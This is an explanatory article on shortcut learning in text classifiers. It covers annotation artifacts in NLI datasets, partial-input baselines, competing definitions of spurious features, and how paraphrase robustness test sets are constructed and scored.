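# Shortcut learning in text classifiers and robustness to paraphrase

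## How a text classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. A programmer can write the rules by hand, but most classifiers learn from examples, a method Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call supervised machine learning in *Speech and Language Processing*. People label a set of texts, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly match those labels. The developers then measure its accuracy on labelled texts they kept out of training.

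A classifier's accuracy score measures only how often its labels are correct. If one word happens to appear mostly in negative reviews, a classifier can score well by reacting to that word, whatever the rest of the review means. The word often survives when a tester rewords the reviews, so the classifier may give the same answers, and the tester can easily mistake that stability for understanding.

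Researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. They trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures with a different layout because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended cue. An ordinary test set could not have exposed the mistake, because it comes from the same source as the training data.

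In text, a single word can play the part of the corner. A shortcut feature is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but fails to predict it in other texts where the task is the same. (Formal definitions exist and disagree with one another, as Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows, but the informal one will do for now.)

### Three ways to build a classifier

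The simplest kind of text classifier receives only a bag of words, which is a list of the words in the text and their counts, without their order. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example using a method called naive Bayes. Their training set has three negative reviews ("just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy", "no surprises and very few laughs") and two positive ones ("very powerful", "the most fun film of the summer"). The review to classify is "predictable with no fun".

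For each label, the method multiplies the share of training reviews with that label by a probability for each word of the new review. That probability is the word's count in reviews with the label, plus one, divided by the total number of words in those reviews plus the size of the vocabulary, here 20. The added one stops an unseen word from driving the whole product to zero. The method ignores "with", which never occurs in the training set. With 14 words in the negative reviews and 9 in the positive ones, the scores are:

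- negative: 3/5 × 2/34 × 2/34 × 1/34 ≈ 0.000061
- positive: 2/5 × 1/29 × 1/29 × 2/29 ≈ 0.000033

The classifier correctly labels the review "negative", but for the wrong reason. It counted "fun" towards a positive label, even though the reviewer had no fun. It counted "no" towards a negative label only because an earlier reviewer had complained of "no surprises". It never combined the two words into the phrase "no fun", and the same words in any other order would have produced the same scores.

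A transformer, by contrast, is a neural network that processes each word together with the words around it, so word order can affect its output. BERT, a much-studied example, first learned from large amounts of unlabelled text by guessing masked words from the words on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, developers add an output layer with one score per label and continue training on labelled examples. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, changes the network's internal weights.

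A large language model can also classify text without further training. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model generates the label.

A classifier that has access to word order may still not use it well. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, removed the uninformative word "honestly" from Yelp reviews, then added it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. BERT, fine-tuned on these texts, predicted the correct rating for 63 percent of test reviews with the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern, so that "honestly" went with low ratings, accuracy fell to 36 percent. On short texts with four emotion labels, it fell from 91 percent to 20 percent. They also tested Llama models, which are much larger than BERT, and found that size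 did not reliably help, though those models are now several generations old.

This was a strong cue that the experimenters had planted. The best-known evidence on whether datasets contain such cues when nobody plants them comes from a different task.

### Negation words and natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (usually labeled entailment, contradiction and neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give this premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails that there are at least three people on a loading dock, leaves open whether the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family, and contradicts the hypothesis "A woman is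 not taking money for any of her sticks."

NLI appealed to researchers because it seemed hard to do without understanding both sentences. Training neural networks on it required many examples. For SNLI, the first large English dataset, paid online workers each received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. This produced about 570,000 pairs. SNLI's successor, MultiNLI, uses premises from a wider range of sources.

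Gururangan and colleagues found that the workers had habits when writing hypotheses. Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, presumably because denying something is the quickest way to contradict a caption. Another quick way was to write that the people in the photo were sleeping, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample answers shown to SNLI workers included "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick".

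Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning word-label correlations and similar regularities that come from how the people who wrote the dataset worked. Each example can be correct on its own. The sentence about the woman who takes no money for her sticks does contradict the premise. The problem appears only across the whole dataset, where "not" and related words are concentrated under one label. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the artifacts amounted to many small habits.

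### The partial-input baseline

To measure how much these habits revealed about the labels, the same researchers hid the premises. If a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone, it must be using something other than inference. A model that receives only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline, and it shows how much can be predicted without doing the task. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The tester picks a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened training set, and tests it on the shortened test set.

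Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that works from a bag of words and word pairs. Without the premises, it was right 67 percent of the time on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have been right about 34 percent of the time. On MultiNLI it reached 52 to 54 percent, against about 35 for the most common label. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten NLI datasets. Their model beat the most common label on six of them and got 69 percent on SNLI, where "Nobody" and "sleeping" were again among the words that indicated a contradiction.

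Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that fastText had classified correctly without the premise and examples that it had not. The best of three leading natural language inference systems, all of which were given the premise, scored 93 percent on the first group and 73 percent on the second. They inferred that such systems "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap does suggest some reliance, but 73 percent is far too high for a system that used only the cues fastText used, since fastText got every example in the second group wrong.

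Early work did not separate the claim that a dataset contains a shortcut from the claim that a model trained on the whole input uses it, but later work has. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI examples so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis, including its artifacts, stayed the same. A model that ignored the premise would have failed. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gave the new correct label 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42 percent of the time when neutral became entailment. The title therefore slightly overstates the result, but the model was plainly using the premise much of the time.

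Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a similar test. They replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random, which should turn nearly any pair neutral, and measured how often the prediction changed. Across ten datasets, this rate depended mainly on the dataset. As they added more solved examples to the prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on the test set but less responsive to the swapped text.

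In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence. They searched MultiNLI for surface patterns that correlate with a label, had a language model edit each pattern out while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included negation in the hypothesis. But one of the strongest correlations in the data, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had no reliable effect on either model. A correlation in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but whether a given model uses it still has to be tested. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies partial-input baselines to the newer task of diagnosing failures of AI agents, makes the same distinction.

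These artifacts also appear when language models replace crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI workers had received. BERT fine-tuned on the resulting hypotheses alone reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent on the human-written ones. GPT-4 often used the phrase "swimming in a pool" to write contradictions, and the phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of about 134,000 pairs built from GPT-4's hypotheses.

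Dataset builders can make labels harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. However, a low score is evidence against shortcuts only in the part of the input that the baseline received. Feng and colleagues showed this limit on SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, even though that word is useless to a human reader.

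### One word, four reviews

The effect of rewording is easier to see with a simple classifier, such as a rule that labels any review containing the word "awful" as negative and every other review as positive. Jurafsky and Martin list "awful" among the very informative cues for sentiment, so the rule would correctly label some negative reviews in ordinary use. The examples below show how it labels four short reviews.

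| Review | Correct label | Rule's label | Compared with the first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot was awful | negative | negative | |
| Awful plot | negative | negative | same answer, correct |
| The plot was dreadful | negative | positive | changed answer, wrong |
| The plot was far from awful | positive | negative | same answer, wrong |

"Far from awful" is faint praise, but a classifier with only positive and negative labels should mark it positive. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common way to handle negation, which is to attach a marker to every word that follows "not", "no", "never" or "n't", so that "not awful" no longer counts as "awful". This would not help with "far from awful", because "far from" contains none of those words.

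The rule is useful because its errors are easy to trace, but fine-tuned models are less crude. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran their editing test on BERT with film reviews, none of the 13 word patterns they could check had a significant effect on its predictions, although they did only one training run on each of two datasets. The next section discusses whether a word like "awful" should count as a shortcut at all, since it does express a bad opinion.

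Suppose a tester does not know the classifier's rule and can only see its answers. If every paraphrase keeps the word "awful", as "Awful plot" does, the answers never change. If some replace it, as "The plot was dreadful" does, the answers sometimes change. A paraphrase test would exclude "The plot was far from awful" because it reverses the meaning, but an unchanged answer to that review would be wrong.

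Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, point out that a correct answer is evidence only about the particular phrasing in the test, which gives testers a good reason to reword their examples. They suggest that if a model's answers stay the same across phrasings, success on one may indicate an understanding of the underlying problem. But the "awful" rule also gives the same answer on "Awful plot", without any understanding of the review. A classifier that seldom changes its answer under rewording may therefore still be relying on a shortcut.

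## When a link between a word and a label counts as a shortcut

Reviewers use "awful" to express a bad opinion, so it seems odd to fault a classifier for treating the word as negative. But if most reviews of Steven Spielberg's films are positive, a classifier can also learn to predict "positive" from "Spielberg", even though the name expresses no opinion. Negation is harder to classify. A reader who skipped every "not" would misread many reviews, yet negation words in NLI hypotheses are the best-known shortcut in the field.

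The informal definition of a shortcut feature does not settle these cases, because whether a word still predicts the label in other texts depends on which texts we test. "Awful" will still predict it in most collections of film reviews, but not in a collection full of phrases like "far from awful".

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found the same looseness across 287 papers on correlations that researchers call spurious. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalize to new data in 44 percent of the papers, because it was irrelevant to the task in 36 percent, because it was harmful in 28 percent, and because a human would not use it in 18 percent. Some papers gave several of these reasons. Only 4 percent used a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. The papers that cited poor generalization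 rarely specified which new data.

Researchers who work on language have proposed more exact definitions, but these give different verdicts on the same words.

### Competency problems

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They start from the idea that the meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence or a sarcastic one, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

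p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where xᵢ stands for the presence of a particular word and y for a label. With three labels, as in NLI, each would have a probability of one third. Gardner and colleagues argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, which makes every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. That covers "Spielberg", "not" and "awful" alike.

They accept that "amazing" really is more common in positive reviews, and that a developer who only wants accurate ratings has good reason to use the word as a cue. But they want to measure understanding, and if single words predict the label, a classifier can score well without working out how the words fit together.

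Real datasets depart from this ideal. In Gardner and colleagues' model of how this happens, a writer draws examples from a balanced source but discards those that combine a certain word with a certain label with probability r, drawing another example each time. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the other label's share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 1/3, the share is 1/(2 − 1/3) = 0.6. Collecting more examples from the same writers does not bring the share back to 0.5.

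To detect such a word, they use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples of a balanced two-class dataset, and 240 of them are positive. Then p̂ is 0.6, p₀ is 0.5, and the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.1/0.025 = 4. An uninformative word would reach a value this high by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

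That is strong evidence about a word the tester picked in advance, but a tester who checks a whole vocabulary will find some high values by luck. Gardner and colleagues checked 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 1 percent. To correct for this, they divided that level by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the cutoff to just under z = 5. The word in the example would pass a single test but fail the corrected one, which requires 250 positive examples out of 400.

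A high z means that a correlation is well established, but the correlation may still be weak. A word with 8 positive examples out of 10 has a z of 1.9, while a word that occurs 40,000 times and is positive in 52 percent of cases has a z of 8. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", presumably because workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose.

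Even weak correlations of this kind affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model assigned the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa on RTE, a far smaller NLI dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Real NLI examples contain more than one word, though, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently in context.

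A more basic objection is that the argument also applies to combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word is informative about the label. A model that memorized the pairs would still label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If context can reverse the label a word suggests, it can do the same for a pair of words, so pairs should also be uninformative, and then triples. But if combinations of every length are uninformative, a model can learn nothing from the data.

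Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that language users need defaults. A reader who knows only that someone received a gift is right to assume that the person is happy, because people usually are. Similarly, "awful" is negative by default unless the context overrides it. The competency definition therefore makes more sense as a standard for tests of understanding than as an account of what a good classifier should know about words.

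### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, place the requirement on the classifier instead of the dataset. Someone first names a property Z that should not affect the prediction. One of their examples is the genre of a film when the task is to predict a review's star rating. If replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating, something is wrong. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

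f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases that have probability zero. X(z) is the text as it would have read if the property had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same.

A director's name is an easy case, because a prediction that changes with the name violates the condition. Whether "awful" counts as a shortcut depends on the choice of Z. The prediction should change when "wonderful" replaces "awful", because the opinion changes, but not when "dreadful" replaces it, because only the wording changes.

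The definition needs causal knowledge in several places. The formula cannot determine which properties are irrelevant, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgment to the analyst. The counterfactual texts also usually do not exist. For example, nobody wrote the same review of the same film with a different actor in it. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet on ordinary data, and the right condition depends on how the data arose.

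With star ratings, the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same correct label. If Z is genre, five-star reviews of comedies and romances should receive the same spread of predictions. With "helpful" votes on product reviews, the text comes first and readers then vote on it. If Z is whether the review is favorable, and favorable reviews get more votes only because books attract both favorable reviews and generous voters, predictions must be independent of Z across all reviews, regardless of label. If the correlation instead comes from how reviews were selected for the dataset, the condition within each label can apply again. These conditions are weaker than the definition, because a classifier can meet the right one and still change its answer on individual texts when Z changes.

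Choosing the wrong condition can make a model less robust. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews after altering the words "the" and "a" so that their spelling correlated with the score. They added a training penalty for violating one condition or the other, then switched the spelling and counted changed predictions. With the condition that fitted the data, 1.4 percent of predictions changed. The best result with the other condition was 2.8 percent, with lower accuracy. In a separate task of recognizing clothing products from their reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words than training with no penalty did.

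Negation in NLI fits this framework less well. A classifier strictly invariant to "not" would have to give the same answer for "The differential will grow" and "The differential will not grow". Veitch and colleagues still applied their penalty to negation words in MultiNLI, and it greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation. This is probably because the condition within each label allows a classifier to use the word. A classifier that always gave the correct label would satisfy the condition, even though its answers changed whenever "not" changed the label.

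### Informative words and words that affect the label

Gardner and colleagues look at whether a word predicts the label, while Veitch and colleagues look at what happens when a property of the text changes. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that a word can count as a shortcut under either approach but not the other. Every sentence in the grammar has a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

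Suppose the reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and negative pizza sentences and positive sushi sentences with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 40 percent and 10 percent, so 80 percent of pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" is informative about the label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the correct label. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, α would be negative, and a classifier that relied on "pizza" would usually be wrong.

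Conversely, a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose four endings are equally common. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are negative. Each verb and each adjective occurs equally often with both labels, so neither is informative by itself. Yet changing only the verb or only the adjective always reverses the label.

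This perfect balance is very unlikely in practice. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences that use the plain verb, and β₋ the share of negative sentences that do. The verb is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋, so both are uninformative only when the two shares equal one half. If β₊ is 95 percent and β₋ is 80 percent, "wasn't" occurs in 5 percent of positive sentences and 20 percent of negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, 80 percent of those containing "wasn't" are then negative. This can happen simply because people say "wasn't great" more often than "wasn't bad", even if no annotator is biased.

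Almost every word in a real dataset correlates with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worrying when the word is informative but changing it would not affect the label, as with "pizza". Finding such correlations takes domain knowledge, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review does not depend on who acted in the film. He also argues that these correlations are likely to be fragile, because how often people praise pizza varies from one collection of texts to another, while the meaning of "delicious" hardly varies.

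His analysis does not explain why a link between negation and a label should look more suspicious than one between an adjective and a label. In the toy grammar, both definitions treat "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, since either word can be informative and changing either reverses the label.

The "pizza" kind of correlation can also interfere with learning the real rule. In the balanced example, a sentence is negative when it contains either a negated verb or a negative adjective but not both, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small two-layer network that learns an XOR rule from data with an additional, simpler feature that correlates with the label. The simple feature eventually suppresses learning of the real rule, and when the correlation is as strong as possible, the network always ends up relying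 on the simple feature instead.

### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities from the theory of causation to distinguish negation from directors' names. Both concern the correct label, with the rest of the text held fixed.

- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that contain the word and have label y. It is the probability that the label would no longer be y if a different word that fits the context stood in its place.
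- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that lack the word and do not have label y. It is the probability that the label would become y if the word were there.

A feature's probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency (PS) vary with the context, so Joshi and colleagues average each over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, because some context can always override the word's link to the label. They acknowledge this and suggest accepting a feature if its PS is high.

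In the review "The plot was not good", the word "not" is necessary for the negative label, because removing it makes the review positive. But adding "not" to a positive review does not reliably make it negative. "A great film, and long" becomes "A great film, and not long", which is still praise. A classifier that ignored "not" would mislabel the first review, and one that labeled every review containing "not" as negative would mislabel the last. A good classifier has to use the word together with whatever it modifies.

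The same holds in NLI. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If "not" is replaced with a blank, a reader cannot tell what the label should be. In other examples, "not" makes no difference. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis says that the woman angrily remarks that something "will not work", "angrily" already contradicts the premise.

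To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and then labeled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is tiny, but the estimates for negation and word overlap are much higher than the one for punctuation.

The definitions treat the four hard cases as follows. The last column extends the reasoning of Joshi and colleagues to "awful", which they did not test.

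| Feature | Competency problems | Counterfactual invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Awful" in a film review | spurious | may affect the prediction, but the choice between synonyms may not | high sufficiency; necessary in short reviews, less so in long ones |
| "Not" in a film review | spurious if it correlates with a label | may affect the prediction | necessary but not sufficient |
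| A director's name | spurious if it correlates with a label | may not affect the prediction | neither |
| Negation in an NLI hypothesis | spurious | may affect the prediction | necessary but not sufficient |

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the distinction matters in practice. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the examples in MultiNLI, and they made 90 percent of those neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap, which often occurs with entailment.

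A tester can check whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. Changing a necessary feature may also change the correct label, so the tester has to keep the feature and change the context, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of examples that had high overlap but a label other than entailment. On HANS, which other researchers had built to expose reliance on overlap, BERT was right 12.9 percent of the time and RoBERTa-large 56.2 percent. On similar examples from MultiNLI, they were right 82.5 and 93.6 percent of the time. The HANS examples include passives and adverbs such as "probably" that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar grammar.

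They also trained RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature no longer correlated with the label, and measured how easily a simple probe could still detect the feature in the network's internal state. On their scale, where higher means easier, the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. This fits the idea that a network must represent a necessary feature to combine it with others. However, two other methods of weakening the correlation left "!!" almost as easy to detect as before (42.9 and 48.5), so the contrast depends partly on the method. Removing word overlap directly from the internal state sharply reduced accuracy, but removing "!!" hardly reduced it.

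Later work applies the same two measures to model behavior. For example, *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* estimates them for the features inside a classifier.

That 2024 paper uses the estimates to counter spurious correlations. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures the necessity and sufficiency of the features that current language models cite when explaining a decision. The average correlation between the order in which a model listed three features and their measured importance ranged from 0.014 to 0.755, depending on the model, task and measure. A model's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to which features it used.

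### When a paraphrase removes the word

"The plot was dreadful", for example, is a label-preserving paraphrase of "The plot was awful", because the correct label for both is negative. Under any of these definitions, a good classifier should give the same answer for both sentences, but the definitions differ in what a tester can conclude from the result.

If replacing a negative word in a review with "dreadful" changed the classifier's answer, Gardner and colleagues would take that as a sign that the classifier had relied on the original word. An unchanged answer would be weak evidence of competence, because "dreadful" probably correlates with negative reviews too, and the classifier may have relied on that word instead.

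Paraphrasing a text directly tests counterfactual invariance, with wording as the irrelevant property Z. This also holds if a paraphrase of "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves out the director's name. But the definition only requires a classifier's answers for the original and the paraphrase to match, so both can be wrong. A classifier that labels every text "negative" is perfectly invariant. When Veitch and colleagues made the penalty too strong on MultiNLI, the model gave every input the same label, and its accuracy on the worst-performing group fell to zero.

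Under Eisenstein's argument, the tester must also know whether the missing word affected the label. If it did not, as with "pizza", the paraphrase can drop it or use a more general word. If it did, something else in the paraphrase must have the same effect on the label.

This matters most for necessary words such as "not". Deleting "not" from "The differential will not grow" reverses the hypothesis, so the result is not a paraphrase and a good classifier should change its answer. Rewriting the sentence as "The differential will stay the same size" also removes "not" but keeps the contradiction, so the answer should stay the same. A word with a high probability of necessity can still allow such a rewrite, because Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity with replacements that only had to fit the context, whereas a paraphraser looks for the few that preserve the label.

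Ravuru and Srivastava made edits of this second kind when they removed negation from MultiNLI hypotheses while trying to preserve the relation to the premise. BERT's probability for contradiction fell by 7.9 percentage points on average, which suggests that the model depended partly on the negation words themselves. Some of the drop may have occurred because the edits changed the meaning. A human reviewer checked 50 of their NLI edits, covering all ten patterns, and found that 5 had narrowed or softened the original, for example by turning "never" into "rarely".

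Ravuru and Srivastava's edits to film reviews, which removed sentiment words, had no such effect. They had expected this, reasoning that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures. But each edited review still had to convey the same opinion, and other opinion words could do that. BERT's answers would have stayed the same whether it understood the reviews or only added up the remaining opinion words.

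## How paraphrase sets are built and consistency is computed

To measure how often a classifier changes its answer when a text is reworded, a tester has to decide what counts as a rewording and how to count the changes. Both decisions can affect the score considerably.

### Same meaning or same label

The strictest rule for a paraphrase set is that all wordings must mean exactly the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to factual and mathematical questions. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question and then check whether the two versions were interchangeable. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model checked that each version entailed the other, since two sentences that entail each other carry the same information. The researchers discarded any rewording that failed either check. Human annotators reviewed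 about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset.

A few bad paraphrases matter most when the model under test rarely changes its answer. On 2.7 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4.1-mini was right on the original but wrong on most rewordings, or the reverse. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, the figure fell to 1.4 percent. The difference is only about a dozen problems, but it suggests that bad paraphrases caused up to half of the model's apparent inconsistency. For the weaker LLaMA-3 8B, the same change made little difference (13.7 percent against 13.1).

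Paraphrases also rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing language models across languages, points out that they are often only similar in meaning and carry different amounts of information. Even "Awful plot" drops the past tense of "The plot was awful".

Many tests therefore settle for less. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, use quasi-paraphrases, a looser notion from linguistics that does not require logical equivalence. For a classifier, an obvious place to draw the line is the label. Srikanth and colleagues define a label-preserving paraphrase by three conditions:

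- It has the same correct label as the original.
- It does not contradict the rest of the example.
- It fits the situation that the original describes.

Such a paraphrase may add or drop small details. In one example, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, and the question is whether the sentence "The man got a discount" makes it more likely that he is smiling. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" is not equivalent, since it adds a percentage and a coupon, but it still counts as a paraphrase because it supports the same conclusion for the same reason.

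They rejected a worker's paraphrase of "You are too lazy to get out of bed", a sentence that counts against the claim that it is okay to cancel a job interview. The worker had written that you are feeling sick and cannot make yourself rise from bed. The two sentences describe much the same scene, but the paraphrase replaces laziness with sickness, which is a good excuse for canceling. They also rejected a sentence about skateboarders waxing their boards because the skateboarders in the original were adjusting their wheels. The paraphrase described a different situation, even though the label might well have stayed the same.

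Whether a rewording preserves the label depends on the task. "The plot was a bit dull" can replace "The plot was awful" if the labels are positive and negative, but not if they are star ratings. A tester who borrows paraphrases from another task has to recheck them, which is hard to automate. Srikanth and colleagues tried NLI models and found them too strict.

### Rewording the text or the instruction

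A prompted language model receives a text to classify and an instruction that describes the task, and a tester can reword either one. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, reworded only the instruction. They had language models rephrase each task description, then ran every text with 30 versions of the description, including the original. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 classified a question differently after a slight change to the description of one label.

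Rewording only the instruction measures how much the model's answers depend on how the developer phrased the task. It doesn't detect reliance on a particular word in the text, because the text stays the same. A classifier that looks only for the word "awful" would be perfectly consistent, since it ignores the instruction. Fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT usually receive no instruction, so testers can only reword the text.

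### Building PaRTE

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, built a test set called PaRTE from the test examples of RTE, which has only two labels, entailed and not entailed. They began with 2,400 premise-hypothesis pairs.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| A paraphrasing program writes three versions of every premise and hypothesis | 14,400 sentences |
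| A filter drops versions that share too many words with the original | 2,449 sentences |
| Crowdworkers judge grammar and similarity of meaning | 1,350 sentences |
| The researchers match the new sentences with the original pairs | 1,178 paraphrased examples |
| The researchers check by hand that the original label still holds | 1,126 paraphrased examples |

The word filter uses the Jaccard index, the number of words that occur in both sentences divided by the number that occur in either. The cutoff of 0.75 eliminated 83 percent of the sentences, so the program had usually changed very little. The index does not reflect which words change. "The plot was dreadful" shares three of five words with "The plot was awful", for an index of 0.6, and "Awful plot" shares two of four, for 0.5. Both would pass, although only "The plot was dreadful" loses the word "awful".

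The crowdworkers rated similarity of meaning from 0 to 100, and Verma and colleagues kept sentences that scored above 75. The researchers also asked the crowdworkers about grammar, because careless paraphrasing can create a new shortcut. In an earlier test set built around paraphrases, bad grammar had been a clue to the label.

The last check was necessary because a rewording can seem close in meaning and still change what follows from the premise. This happened in 52 of the 1,178 examples, or about 4 percent. A model that correctly changed its answer on one of them would have looked inconsistent. The models that Verma and colleagues tested changed their predictions on 8 to 16 percent of the final examples, so including 52 wrongly labeled ones could have noticeably distorted the results.

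The surviving paraphrases are still not exact equivalents. In one premise, the cost of security for a summit "is expected to top $150 million", and in the paraphrase it "will top" that sum. The paraphrase is stronger, but both versions entail the hypothesis that more than $150 million will probably be spent.

PaRTE has 402 examples with a reworded premise, 602 with a reworded hypothesis and 122 with both. Most original pairs have only one reworded version, which is enough to see whether a prediction changes but gives a poor idea of how a model would do across the many ways of wording the same problem.

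### Building ParaNLU

Srikanth and colleagues had people write several wordings of each problem for their dataset, ParaNLU. The dataset covers two kinds of reasoning, each with two possible answers. In defeasible NLI, a model decides whether a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In abductive NLI, a model reads two observations and chooses the more plausible of two accounts of what happened in between. For example, if George decides to buy a TV and it turns out just as he had hoped, he probably did not unpack one with a cracked screen.

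The paraphrase set draws on 250 problems from an abductive dataset and 250 from each of three defeasible ones. Workers rewrote the two possible explanations in the abductive problems and the new piece of information in the defeasible ones, and left the rest unchanged. Three workers each wrote three paraphrases per problem. As they typed, the screen showed how many words their version shared with the original, which encouraged them to vary the wording.

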